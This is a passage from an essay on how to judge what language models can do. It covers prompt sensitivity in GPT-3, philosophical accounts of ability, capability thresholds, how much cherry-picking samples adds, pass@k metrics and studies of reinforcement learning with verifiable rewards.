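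On Curie, the plain prompt scored 33.3 without examples, well above the 27.9 that OpenAI's format scored with ten. Adding ten examples to the plain prompt barely raised its score. Reynolds and McDonell state the plain prompt's advantage without qualification, but on Babbage it scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. Only the masterful translator prompt beat OpenAI's ten-example format on both models.

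They also did not beat OpenAI's best published scores, 36.4 and 38.3. OpenAI had used 64 examples, which API limits prevented them from trying. The comparison is not quite fair to them, because when they reran OpenAI's prompt with one example, it scored seven to ten points below the published figures. They thought OpenAI might have changed the API or used settings it hadn't reported.

The experiment does show that GPT-3's low zero-shot scores were partly due to the prompt. Given OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the models often didn't attempt a translation, and instead continued with another French sentence or printed blanks as if for a student to fill in. When Reynolds and McDonell added a single example to the plain prompt, both models' scores dropped. Judging by the outputs, GPT-3 seemed to be treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

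This supports the defenders much better than a screenshot does. The plain prompt names two languages and contains no translated words, and the scores are averages over a large standard test set, so nobody picked the best samples. A system that knew no French could not get such scores by luck. The main limitation is that Reynolds and McDonell measured only one task, for lack of time and money. They say that similar changes improved many of OpenAI's other weak zero-shot prompts, particularly for answering questions, but they give no scores.

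### Whether it is one ability

If a model translates well after one prompt but carries on in French after another, it may be misleading to say that it has a single ability to translate, which the second prompt fails to bring out. Nostalgebraist raised this doubt after reading tens of thousands of samples from GPT models, many of them from his Tumblr bot. He saw the models get the same fact right, then wrong, then right again, and could find "no single, stable trove of skills" behind the successes. The samples looked to him more like imitations of thousands of different people, almost independent of one another.

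Nostalgebraist compared the problem to a mathematics test on which someone scores 50%. We usually assume that such a person knows half the material, or knows all of it and got tired. But someone could also get that score by failing whenever a question says "solve for x" and succeeding whenever it says "find x", or by playing the part of a weak student. He thought that language models constantly failed in these stranger ways. If he was right, Gwern's count of good poems measures how often GPT-3 succeeded, but doesn't show that it had a skill in the sense that a person does.

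He also pointed out that people use their knowledge of language and of the task when they improve a prompt, so the result comes from the person and the machine together. He published the essay as an unfinished draft, with a note that he no longer fully endorsed it.

In an example from a reply to the essay, GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, 50% of the time after ten solved examples, and 76% of the time when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python. The Python prompt gave no extra information about how to sort.

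Gwern's side could say that GPT-3 had the ability to sort and needed the right prompt. Nostalgebraist suspected instead that it had no general method for sorting, only compressed memories of many programming tutorials that happened to include short lists. His reason was that GPT-3's sorting depended on context, while its grasp of English grammar was reliable everywhere.

The best answer to the doubt builds on nostalgebraist's own concession that if some prompt works on every variation of a task, the model surely knows how to do it. Instead of claiming that "GPT-3 can sort", a defender can therefore claim only that, with the Python prompt, it correctly sorts new lists of five numbers about three times in four, and leave open how it stores its skills. Failures under other prompts limit this claim but don't contradict it, and a person who has the prompt can use the ability.

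We can then test whether two prompts draw on the same ability. Reynolds and McDonell recommended scoring a model both with and without the cases in which it never attempts the task. If one prompt produces far fewer translations than another, but equally good ones, it is just worse at requesting a translation, and there is no reason to think that two abilities are involved. If its translations are worse, nostalgebraist's picture becomes more plausible. According to him, a follow-up experiment by the blogger janus seemed to confirm that GPT-3's weaker prompt was just worse at requesting translations.

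Later models gave a different result on the sorting task. When someone repeated the test on davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model, it sorted five numbers easily whatever the prompt. With ten numbers, the special prompt's advantage over solved examples mostly did not reappear. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from Mistral, performed about equally well with each prompt at every list length, and its accuracy fell below 100% only when the lists reached about 40 numbers.

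These models could sort, at least up to that length, by nostalgebraist's own standard of reliability across contexts. Their results don't show how GPT-3 did it, and they concern one simple task.

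## What it means to say that a model can do something

GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 76% of the time with one prompt and 28% with another. Two people who accept both figures can still disagree about whether GPT-3 can sort, because "can" may express at least three different claims about a model:

1. The model has produced a correct answer.
2. With a stated prompt and settings, on a stated kind of question, the model answers correctly at a stated rate that is above the guess rate.
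3. The model answers correctly often enough to rely on when people ask it ordinary questions in their own words.

Much of the argument over GPT-3 came from people defending one of these claims with evidence for another.

### What evidence each claim needs

A single genuine transcript of a correct answer proves that the model has produced that answer at least once, even if it fails on every later attempt.

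A claim about how often a model succeeds needs reliable elicitation, with enough attempts to distinguish the model's success rate from the rate expected by guessing. Suppose each question has twenty options, so guessing gets 5% right on average, and a model gets 10% right. Random guessing would do at least that well 26% of the time on a test of twenty questions, but only about 3% of the time on a test of a hundred.

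A claim about ordinary use needs a sample of the requests people actually make, run with the settings they actually have, without rewording prompts or discarding outputs. The success rate required depends on how serious a mistake would be, so whoever makes the claim should state a rate. High rates take many trials to establish. By the rule of three, if something never happens in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about $3/n$. Showing that a model makes a mistake less than once in a hundred requests therefore takes about 300 requests without a mistake.

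A selected success doesn't establish how often a model succeeds, because it is compatible with almost any success rate. Even a success that luck could hardly explain, such as a long working program, shows only that the model does better than guessing. Nor does a measured success rate establish that the model will be reliable in ordinary use. The tester's prompt may be better than the ones users write, the test questions may be easier than theirs, and a rate far above guessing may still be too low to rely on. For example, a model that gives the exact year of an obscure battle 40% of the time does much better than chance, but it is wrong too often to use as a reference.

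A model can be unreliable and still do better than guessing, so critics are mistaken when they conclude from its unreliability that it does not. Nor does being reliable guarantee that a model does better than guessing. If 97% of someone's messages are harmless, a filter that labels every message harmless is right 97% of the time without detecting any harmful ones.

Gwern's principle that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence is about what some prompt can bring out, while Marcus and Davis's complaint that you can never really trust GPT-3 is about ordinary use. Both can be true of the same model, so this part of the dispute is partly about wording. But the dispute is also about more than wording. The subtitle of Marcus and Davis's article in MIT Technology Review said that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about", which is a claim about why its answers are right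 or wrong. A success rate alone can't settle that, since a model can be right for a bad reason.

### The lucky darts player

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in saying what people can do. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Kenny concludes that this player "does not have the ability to hit the bull".

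According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), Kenny was arguing against the theory that ability is just a kind of possibility. Most logics of possibility include the principle that whatever happens is possible. If ability obeyed this principle, the darts player would have the ability to hit the bullseye because he once did.

A defender of the theory can reply that ability follows a weaker logic without this principle. Kenny's second example is harder to answer. Asked to pick a card from a pack (face down, presumably), I have the ability to pick one that is either red or black. I don't have the ability to pick a red one on request, or to pick a black one on request. But even the weakest standard logic of possibility includes the principle

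$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \to (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B),$$

which says that if one or the other is possible, then the first is possible or the second is. One response, from the philosopher Mark Brown, is that an ability depends on a whole set of possible situations. On recent versions of this view, a person must succeed reliably enough across situations close to the actual one.

Cherry-picking is like turning over cards until a red one comes up and showing you only that card, so that I seem to have picked red on request.

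It sounds odd to say that a player who has just hit the bullseye wasn't able to hit it. The philosopher Alfred Mele accounts for this by distinguishing two senses of ability. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they in fact do, such as roll a six with a fair die. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much. A single transcript shows that a model can do something in the simple sense, but people who share transcripts usually want readers to conclude that the model has something closer to an intentional ability.

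A single failure doesn't settle whether someone has an ability either. A good golfer who misses an easy putt hasn't lost the ability to make such putts. This supports Gwern's view of failures, but Kenny's darts player counts against the other half of Gwern's principle, that a success proves an ability, because luck can easily explain one bullseye in a lifetime of throws.

Defenders and users of a model can mean different things by ability, one general and the other specific. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she can't serve now. Defenders of GPT-3 were usually claiming something like a general ability, while a user with a bad prompt cares about the specific one.

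General abilities also differ in the range of conditions they cover. Simon Kittle calls an ability local if a person can use it only in a narrow range of circumstances, as when a tennis player can serve only in still air on a good court with no distractions. GPT-3's ability to sort was fairly local.

### Harding and Sharadin on trying

A traditional theory, the conditional analysis, holds that a person has an ability to do something if she would do it if she tried. A golfer who misses a shot she is able to make is a problem for this theory, since she tried and failed. Romy Jaster's more recent account avoids the problem by holding that a person has the ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to.

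Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Philosophers often reserve the word "ability" for agents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Harding and Sharadin assume for convenience that models are not agents, but their analysis does not depend on this assumption. They note that people already describe non-agents as able to do things, for example when they hope that a detector will be able to find a particle.

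Harding and Sharadin treat the model as only the fixed function that turns a text into scores for the next token. The prompt, the temperature and the rule for drawing tokens are background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert tells Ming vases from forgeries. The expert may do badly in poor light but still has the skill. Harding and Sharadin think a bad prompt can hide a model's capability in the same way.

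Succeeding at a task once is not enough to count as being able to do it. For example, an imaginary program called UNIFORM ignores its prompt and picks every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. It could produce any text that a language model has ever produced, yet hardly anyone would say that it can translate or do arithmetic.

They believe most researchers implicitly use a stricter definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds across many questions under some set of background conditions. This rules out UNIFORM but is still too permissive. For example, if the prompt for 23 + 34 began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, and the prompt for every other sum gave its answer in the same way, the model would get every sum right without doing any addition.

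Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably correct across questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", but they don't mean that the model has a will or feels effort.

They propose a test for trying that looks only at behaviour:

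- The output changes when someone changes the question in a way that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when someone changes the wording in a way that doesn't matter.

If a model is adding 23 and 34, its output should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". A model told to output 57 fails the first test, because it still answers 57 after the numbers change. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to answer 57, but it will probably fail the second test. A model can be trying to add, and pass both tests, but still get the sum wrong.

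The test works best at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, a tester would have to compare how often each answer appears, not single outputs.

This kind of test can also expose a model that gets good results for the wrong reason. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on questions where those rules give the wrong answer. Memorised answers are a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set would not show that it could work out causes.

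They derive a procedure for testing a model from this analysis. The tester prepares many questions and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The tester then discards the outputs that fail a predetermined test of whether the model was trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

Discarding outputs is a form of selection, so it matters when the tester decides which ones to discard. After seeing GPT-3's answers to the blarg question, the enthusiast decided that it was acting like a dumb human whenever it got the question wrong. In effect, he discarded its failures as cases of not trying. Harding and Sharadin require the tester to choose a test for trying before seeing the answers, and to apply it to right answers as well as wrong ones. They also warn against relying on the result if the model tries on only a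 narrow range of questions.

They give no general success rate that counts as "reliably". For a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single case may cause concern. The standard also depends on where people will use the model and how much inaccuracy they can accept. If Kevin has memorised a particular set of vases, an auctioneer who sells only those vases can employ him to spot forgeries, even though he can't tell Ming vases from forgeries in general.

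Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison between two models should use the best conditions for each, which may mean different prompts. They disagree here with HELM, a large evaluation project that deliberately gave every model the same prompts. They also distinguish two ways a prompt can help. Adding solved examples makes a model more likely to try the task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries, so in their view the model usually keeps the capability.

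The hardest case for their account is one where the training works perfectly, and no prompt ever gets the model to attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model can no longer produce hate speech, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised the same objection about people. In his example, a man has such a strong aversion to red sweets that he cannot touch one, although he would take one if he chose to. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the statement about the model is either true or false, and suggest that they could add a requirement that the model be reasonably likely to do something that leads to success.

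Their behavioural test also has limits. In translation, almost any change of wording changes the task, so there may be no harmless changes to try. The test also can't distinguish understanding from a skill with word statistics that produces the same outputs in all conditions. It therefore can't settle Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 doesn't know what it is talking about, unless that claim implies some difference in behaviour.

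### Definitions with thresholds

Some researchers have put numbers on "reliably". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, wanted to know whether a kind of training that rewards correct answers gives models new capabilities or only brings out old ones. They trained models on single operations in made-up algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. For each problem, they sort a model by its success rate:

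- Below about 0.023, it is incapable of solving the problem.
- At 0.125 or above, it is capable.
- Anywhere in between, it is in a "transitional" state.

Both numbers depend on how many samples a tester draws. The lower one is 3/128, or about 0.023, which is the rule of three applied to 128 draws without a success. With 1,000 draws it would be 0.003. The upper one is 1/8, the rate at which eight draws produce one correct answer on average. Wang and colleagues say this rate separates a stable capability from lucky guesses, but "stable" is too strong a word, because all eight draws would still fail 34% of the time.

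Whether 0.125 rules out luck depends on the question. One of the paper's algebraic systems has 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 possible elements, so a blind guess would almost never be right. But on a question with four options, a guesser would be right 25% of the time and count as capable. A model that is right 1% of the time in the system with 17,576 elements does about 176 times better than blind guessing, yet it falls below the lower threshold and counts as incapable.

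The thresholds also affect what counts as elicitation. If a model gets each of five independent steps right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the problem rises to $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$. Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability because the model has crossed both thresholds. But 400 samples drawn before the training would have contained about one correct solution on average, so someone willing to draw that many could equally say that the training elicited a capability the model already had.

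Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who propose what they call the Master Key Hypothesis, define capability by an average. Let $m(q,p)$ be the model's score on question $q$ with prompt $p$. The capability is present if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

where the left side is the average score over a range of questions and prompts and $\tau$ is a baseline. In words, they ask for more than the formula does: the average must be significantly above the baseline, and must hold up under small changes to the questions and prompts. The definition gives no value for the baseline, so a tester can set it at the guess rate for each task. It also gives little credit for a prompt that works only in one exact wording.

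Under this definition, a model could lack a capability even if a rare prompt brings it out very well. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means changing the model's internal activity while it runs. In one experiment, they measured how step-by-step reasoning changes the internal activity of Qwen1.5-14B, and added that change to the smaller Qwen1.5-7B. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.0% under an ordinary prompt to 20.1%, without any training. The version of the smaller model trained to follow instructions scored 18.2% when told to reason step by step.

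Any threshold also depends on how the tester marks the answers. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, saw a model's score on a set of reasoning tasks fall by almost half after further training. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing, so the scoring program didn't count the answer as correct. The training had stopped teaching it when to end its output. When Li and colleagues restored that part of the training, without changing the data, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44. They define capability as a stable pattern of behaviour under structured conditions, partly so that people won't mistake a failure like this one for a loss of reasoning.

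### A model that is right on 10% of draws

Imagine a model that gives the right answer on 10% of draws, over a hundred new arithmetic problems. The figure is the same for every reasonable prompt, and the answers are long numbers that nobody could guess. At least three different kinds of behaviour could produce it:

- Even: the model attempts every problem and has a 10% chance of solving each one.
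- Patchy: it always solves ten of the problems and never solves the other ninety.
- Off-task: on each problem, 88% of its outputs don't attempt an answer and just add more problems to the list. Another 10% are right and 2% are wrong.

For comparison, the last column of the table describes a model that picks at random among ten options and so is also right 10% of the time. Balasubramanian and colleagues' definition uses the guess rate as its baseline.

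| Claim or definition | Even | Patchy | Off-task | Random choice of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has produced a correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Succeeds above the guess rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reliable in ordinary use | No | No | No | No |
| Harding and Sharadin | No | Not on the whole set | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Transitional | Capable on 10, incapable on 90 | Transitional | Transitional |
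| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The definitions differ most on the off-task model. When it attempts the arithmetic, it is right ten times in twelve, so Harding and Sharadin would say that it can do the arithmetic, assuming that 83% is reliable enough and that it passes their test for trying. Wang and colleagues count every draw, including those without an answer, so the model does not meet their standard. Nine requests in ten fail, so a user would agree with them until someone found a better prompt.

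Two models can have the same average score even if one solves every problem some of the time and the other always solves the same ten problems and fails the rest. Wang and colleagues' definition distinguishes them because it considers each problem separately. The second model may have a perfectly reliable but narrow capability, if the ten problems share a feature that a person could recognise beforehand. If they have nothing in common except that the model solves them, the capability can be described only by listing them.

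The prompts matter as well. Suppose instead that the model scores 10% with the best of twenty prompts and zero with the other nineteen. Its average over all twenty is 0.5%. Balasubramanian and colleagues could call the capability latent, but would have much less reason to call it present.

Harding and Sharadin's verdict on the even model is the least secure in the table, because it assumes the model would do no better under other background conditions. Suppose the model gives the right answer on 10% of draws and no single wrong answer on more than 2%. A program that drew many samples and returned the most common answer would then almost always be right, without a person choosing among the samples. If a second model were also right on 10% of draws but gave one wrong answer on 60%, the same program would almost always be wrong. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method as a background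 condition, so they could credit the first model with the capability and not the second.

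## How much choosing among samples can add to a result

OpenAI stated in its label on the unicorn story that the story took ten tries. Readers may disagree about whether the nine discarded samples make the published one worthless or hardly matter, but a short calculation limits how much choosing among the ten could have improved the result.

### Keeping one sample out of N

Suppose a model produces a particular output with probability $p$ on each draw, and a person draws $N$ samples and keeps one. The person can keep that output only if at least one of the draws produced it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

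$$P(\text{the person keeps it}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np.$$

Keeping one sample out of $N$ multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $N$, however well someone chooses. The outcome can be one exact text or a class of texts, such as coherent stories about unicorns.

Keeping one of $N$ samples adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits to a result, where each bit is a doubling. The limit is 3.3 bits for ten tries, 4.6 for the 25 tries behind OpenAI's Kennedy speech, and 10 for a thousand.

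We can also measure luck in bits. The random program-writer in the earlier example, which succeeded once in a billion attempts, needed about 30 bits, and a thousand hidden attempts provided only about 10. A guesser choosing between two options, as in the grape juice question, needs one bit, and in five tries it succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.5^5 \approx 0.97$.

Even when luck can't explain a success, leaving out the failed attempts can hide how often the model fails. A model that writes a good story one time in ten has a 65% chance of writing at least one in ten tries. OpenAI took ten tries to get GPT-2's unicorn story. That doesn't suggest the story was a freak accident, but we can't tell from it whether GPT-2 usually wrote that well.

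A rough count of attempts is enough for this calculation. If someone reports 50 tries after making 100, the result is off by one bit. If they report no count, a reader can't tell 2 tries from 2,000, a difference of about 10 bits.

### Choosing at every step

People who wrote fiction with GPT-3 often generated several possible next paragraphs, kept the best and continued from there. With five options at each of ten steps, each choice can make a given paragraph up to 5 times as likely. Together, the ten choices can make the whole text up to $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, times as likely. This adds up to 23 bits, and the person reads only 50 paragraphs. Choosing among 50 finished texts of ten paragraphs each would require reading ten times as much and would add at most 5.6 bits.

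Suppose a model writes a ten-paragraph text, and each paragraph has a one in five chance of being good, whatever came before it (the figure is invented). Without selection, all ten paragraphs are good in about one text in ten million. If someone picks the best of 50 finished texts, all ten are good about 0.0005% of the time. If someone instead picks the best of five candidates for each paragraph before the model continues, each paragraph has a 67% chance of being good, and all ten are good 1.9% of the time. Choosing paragraph by paragraph therefore succeeds about 3,700 times as often, and requires reading 50 paragraphs instead of 500.

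The total number of samples is therefore a poor guide to how much selection went into a text. A reader also needs to know how often the person chose and from how many options. The blogger janus usually published such a count with GPT-3 stories, recording a choice among four continuations as 2 bits. One forum user proposed a stricter count that includes going back. In this scheme, the four options in a 2-bit choice are three new paragraphs and a return to the previous point in the story. Going back has to be counted because a person who could reject all three paragraphs without adding to the total could repeat the step until a good one turned up.

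### The Guardian's eight essays

On 8 September 2020, The Guardian published an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, which the newspaper had asked for about 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. The newspaper had also supplied an opening in which the writer introduces itself as an artificial intelligence.

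In a note under the article, The Guardian's editors explained that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and that they had picked the best parts of each. They described each essay as "unique, interesting" and making a different argument, and said they could have run any one of them whole. Gloning quotes the note in *A Robot Wrote This Entire Article*, a post to an academic mailing list. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), published the same day as the article, criticized the headline for crediting GPT-3 with the entire article when the small print revealed a lot of human help.

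If The Guardian had printed the best of the eight essays, this choice would have added at most 3 bits. That is far too little to explain a fluent 500-word essay by luck, so readers could have taken the article as a fair, if flattering, example of GPT-3's writing. But the editors combined the essays, which gave them much more room to select. If they chose each of ten passages from eight versions, they could have added up to 30 bits. This estimate assumes the number of passages and that each essay contained a version of every passage. Freedom to cut and reorder would raise the total.

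The editors spliced together passages from different GPT-3 essays, so any connection between those passages came from the editors. Since the essays argued different things, the published article's line of argument was also partly theirs. The article is decent evidence that GPT-3 could write good paragraphs on a set theme, but very weak evidence that it could sustain an argument from beginning to end.

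An essay from NYU ITP, a New York University programme in technology and the arts, asked why The Guardian didn't publish GPT-3's eight essays separately if each was good enough to publish. Printing even one of them in full beside the edited version would have shown readers what the editing added. The Guardian's note did give the number of essays, whereas most people who posted GPT-3's writing that summer didn't disclose how many samples they had generated.

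### Pass@k and pass^k

Testers who let a model try a problem several times usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. The opposite measure is pass^k, the probability that all $k$ samples are correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k.$$

For success rates of 2% and 90%, this gives:

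| Samples | pass@k, rate 2% | pass@k, rate 90% | pass^k, rate 2% | pass^k, rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 99.999% | about 0% | 59% |
| 10 | 18% | almost 100% | about 0% | 35% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | about 0% | 0.003% |

With one sample, the second model is 45 times as likely to be right as the first. With a hundred samples, the first model's pass@k is 87% and the second's is nearly 100%, so a reader who saw only those figures would think the models were similar. Pass^k also hides the difference when $k$ is large, because a model that is right nine times in ten and one that is right once in fifty both score close to zero. Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs one proof and can check a hundred attempts, while pass^k suits a company whose model must handle the same kind of refund request a hundred times without a mistake.

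Testers don't know $p$, so they have to estimate these figures. Drawing exactly $k$ samples and noting whether any is right gives a very noisy result. Estimating $p$ first and putting it into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. OpenAI researchers popularised a better method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A tester draws $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones and calculates

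$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. If one sample out of ten is correct and $k$ is 5, there are 252 possible groups of five and 126 of them don't include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%. The simple formula with a rate of 10% would give 41%. The same reasoning gives $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ as the estimate of pass^k, because that is the share of groups in which every sample is correct.

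Testers apply the method to each problem separately and then average over the problems, which can hide how a model's successes are spread across them. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten tries, A's pass@k rises to 99.9% and its pass^k falls to 0.1%, while both of B's scores stay at 50%.

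### Who picks the right sample

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the samples is correct. A person or program has to find the correct sample before anyone can use it, and what we can conclude about the model depends on how they find it.

Choosing among samples works best with an automatic checker. If a user has a program that tests whether code works or a proof is valid, the user can run the model a hundred times and keep a success without knowing the solution in advance. The model and checker together can then do the task at close to the pass@k rate. But the checker has to test the right thing, because a program can pass a short list of tests and still be wrong.

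When someone who already knows the answer does the choosing, they supply part of the result, as with the grape juice prompts. The same is true of pass@k on a published test, where the scoring program checks each sample against an answer key. The score may still show what the model can produce, but a student with a new problem has no key for picking out a correct sample.

Essays and stories are a milder case because a reader can recognise a good paragraph without having written it. Anyone willing to read eight essays could have made the same kind of choice as The Guardian's editors.

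A second model can also choose among the samples, as in best-of-N, but its mistakes limit how much extra samples can help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of answers are right, and that the second model accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of every thousand answers, it accepts about 18 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those it accepts is right 27% of the time, up from 2%. Drawing a million samples instead of a thousand leaves that figure at 27%. A perfect checker would be almost certain to find a right answer among a few hundred samples.

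In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k rather than best-of-N because they wanted to know the limits of what a model could produce, and a poor selector would have missed some of its successes. They made clear that they were not measuring practical usefulness.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had already used pass@k to study repeated sampling. Yue and colleagues used it to ask whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes it more likely to use the ones it had before. Many recent models got much of their skill in mathematics and programming from RLVR, which is a kind of automated selection whose results become part of the model. The model produces several answers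 to a problem, often eight, a program checks them, and the training makes outputs like the right ones more likely.

They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six sets of problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. They sampled both versions at temperature 0.6, using the same prompt without solved examples. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had usually already had some other training.

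The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. A stronger trained model, DAPO-32B, started almost 30 points ahead of its base model on competition problems but still ended up behind. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

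Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had not taught the models to solve new kinds of problem. The problems that a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. For two competition problems, they also calculated how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. These were among the solutions that the base model was most likely to write, though two problems are a small sample.

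Yue and colleagues tested in two ways whether pass@k at large $k$ simply favours base models because their outputs vary more. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's helped only slightly. They also tested a distilled model, which is one trained on a stronger model's written solutions, and it stayed well above the base model at every number of samples. So pass@k can detect an expansion of ability, at least when it is large.

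On this reading, RLVR has much the same effect as picking the best of many samples, except that users don't have to draw the samples themselves. A student who asks a question once gets the pass@1 rate, so the trained model is more useful to that student than a base model that needs 128 tries and an answer key.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

The main objection to this conclusion is that many of the base model's successes may be guesses. Guessing is more likely to succeed when there are fewer possible answers. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that appears in most of these experiments, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would need about 10 bits of luck to be correct. Its pass@k would be 12% with 128 samples and 64% with 1,024.

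Dragoi and colleagues found a more extreme case in a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 tries per problem, the base model had a pass@k of 100%, but so would almost any program that occasionally produced each of the 30 values.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They looked at problems that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. In a school-level set, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, five out of six did, and a seventh was too unclear to judge. The trained models' figures were similar, at 23 out of 25 and four out of six.

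They also picked correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems by hand from 2,048 samples and printed them. Choosing from that many samples adds only 11 bits. Random guessing would produce the right final number at least once in 2,048 samples 87% of the time, so the right answers by themselves prove very little. For problems with short answers, the evidence for the base model's ability is therefore almost entirely in its reasoning, because a system without the ability would need far more than 11 bits of luck to write a long, valid derivation.

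In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, using up to 1,024 samples. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a smaller model to judge each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, most or all of its judgements were favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

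The base model caught up with the trained one when only answers were scored, as Yue and colleagues had found. But when Wen and colleagues counted the reasoning too, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of samples on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was clearest for 2025, and the base model could not have memorised those solutions because the competition took place after its training data ended. The difference was much less apparent on two easier sets, because the base model soon solved those problems with correct reasoning. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point lead for the base model. Wen and colleagues attributed this to Minerva's many physics questions and free-form answers, which were unlike anything in the trained model's training.

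The judge is the weak point of this experiment. If it sometimes accepts bad reasoning, a thousand samples give it many chances to do so, and both models will score too high. This error would tend to narrow the gap between the models, so it can't easily explain the gap. A judge that rejected good reasoning because it was badly laid out would be more of a problem, since base models often write untidily. Using several judgements per solution reduces random errors but not a consistent preference for one style.

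Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound, a sound chain leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one does so 10% of the time (these figures are mine, for illustration). Of all samples, 18% then have a right answer with sound reasoning and 8% have a right answer with flawed reasoning. If training keeps only the samples with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rises from 20% to 69%, and the other 31% have flawed reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

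Programming should be a cleaner test, since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming as in mathematics. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a more recent set of programming problems as the number of samples grew. Guessing therefore explains some of the mathematics results but does little to explain why programming results differ between trained models.

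### Asking for a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues responded to the guessing problem in a different way. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Cover@0.2, for instance, counts only problems that the model gets right at least one time in five. If we write it as $G(\tau)$, then pass@k is a weighted average of its values:

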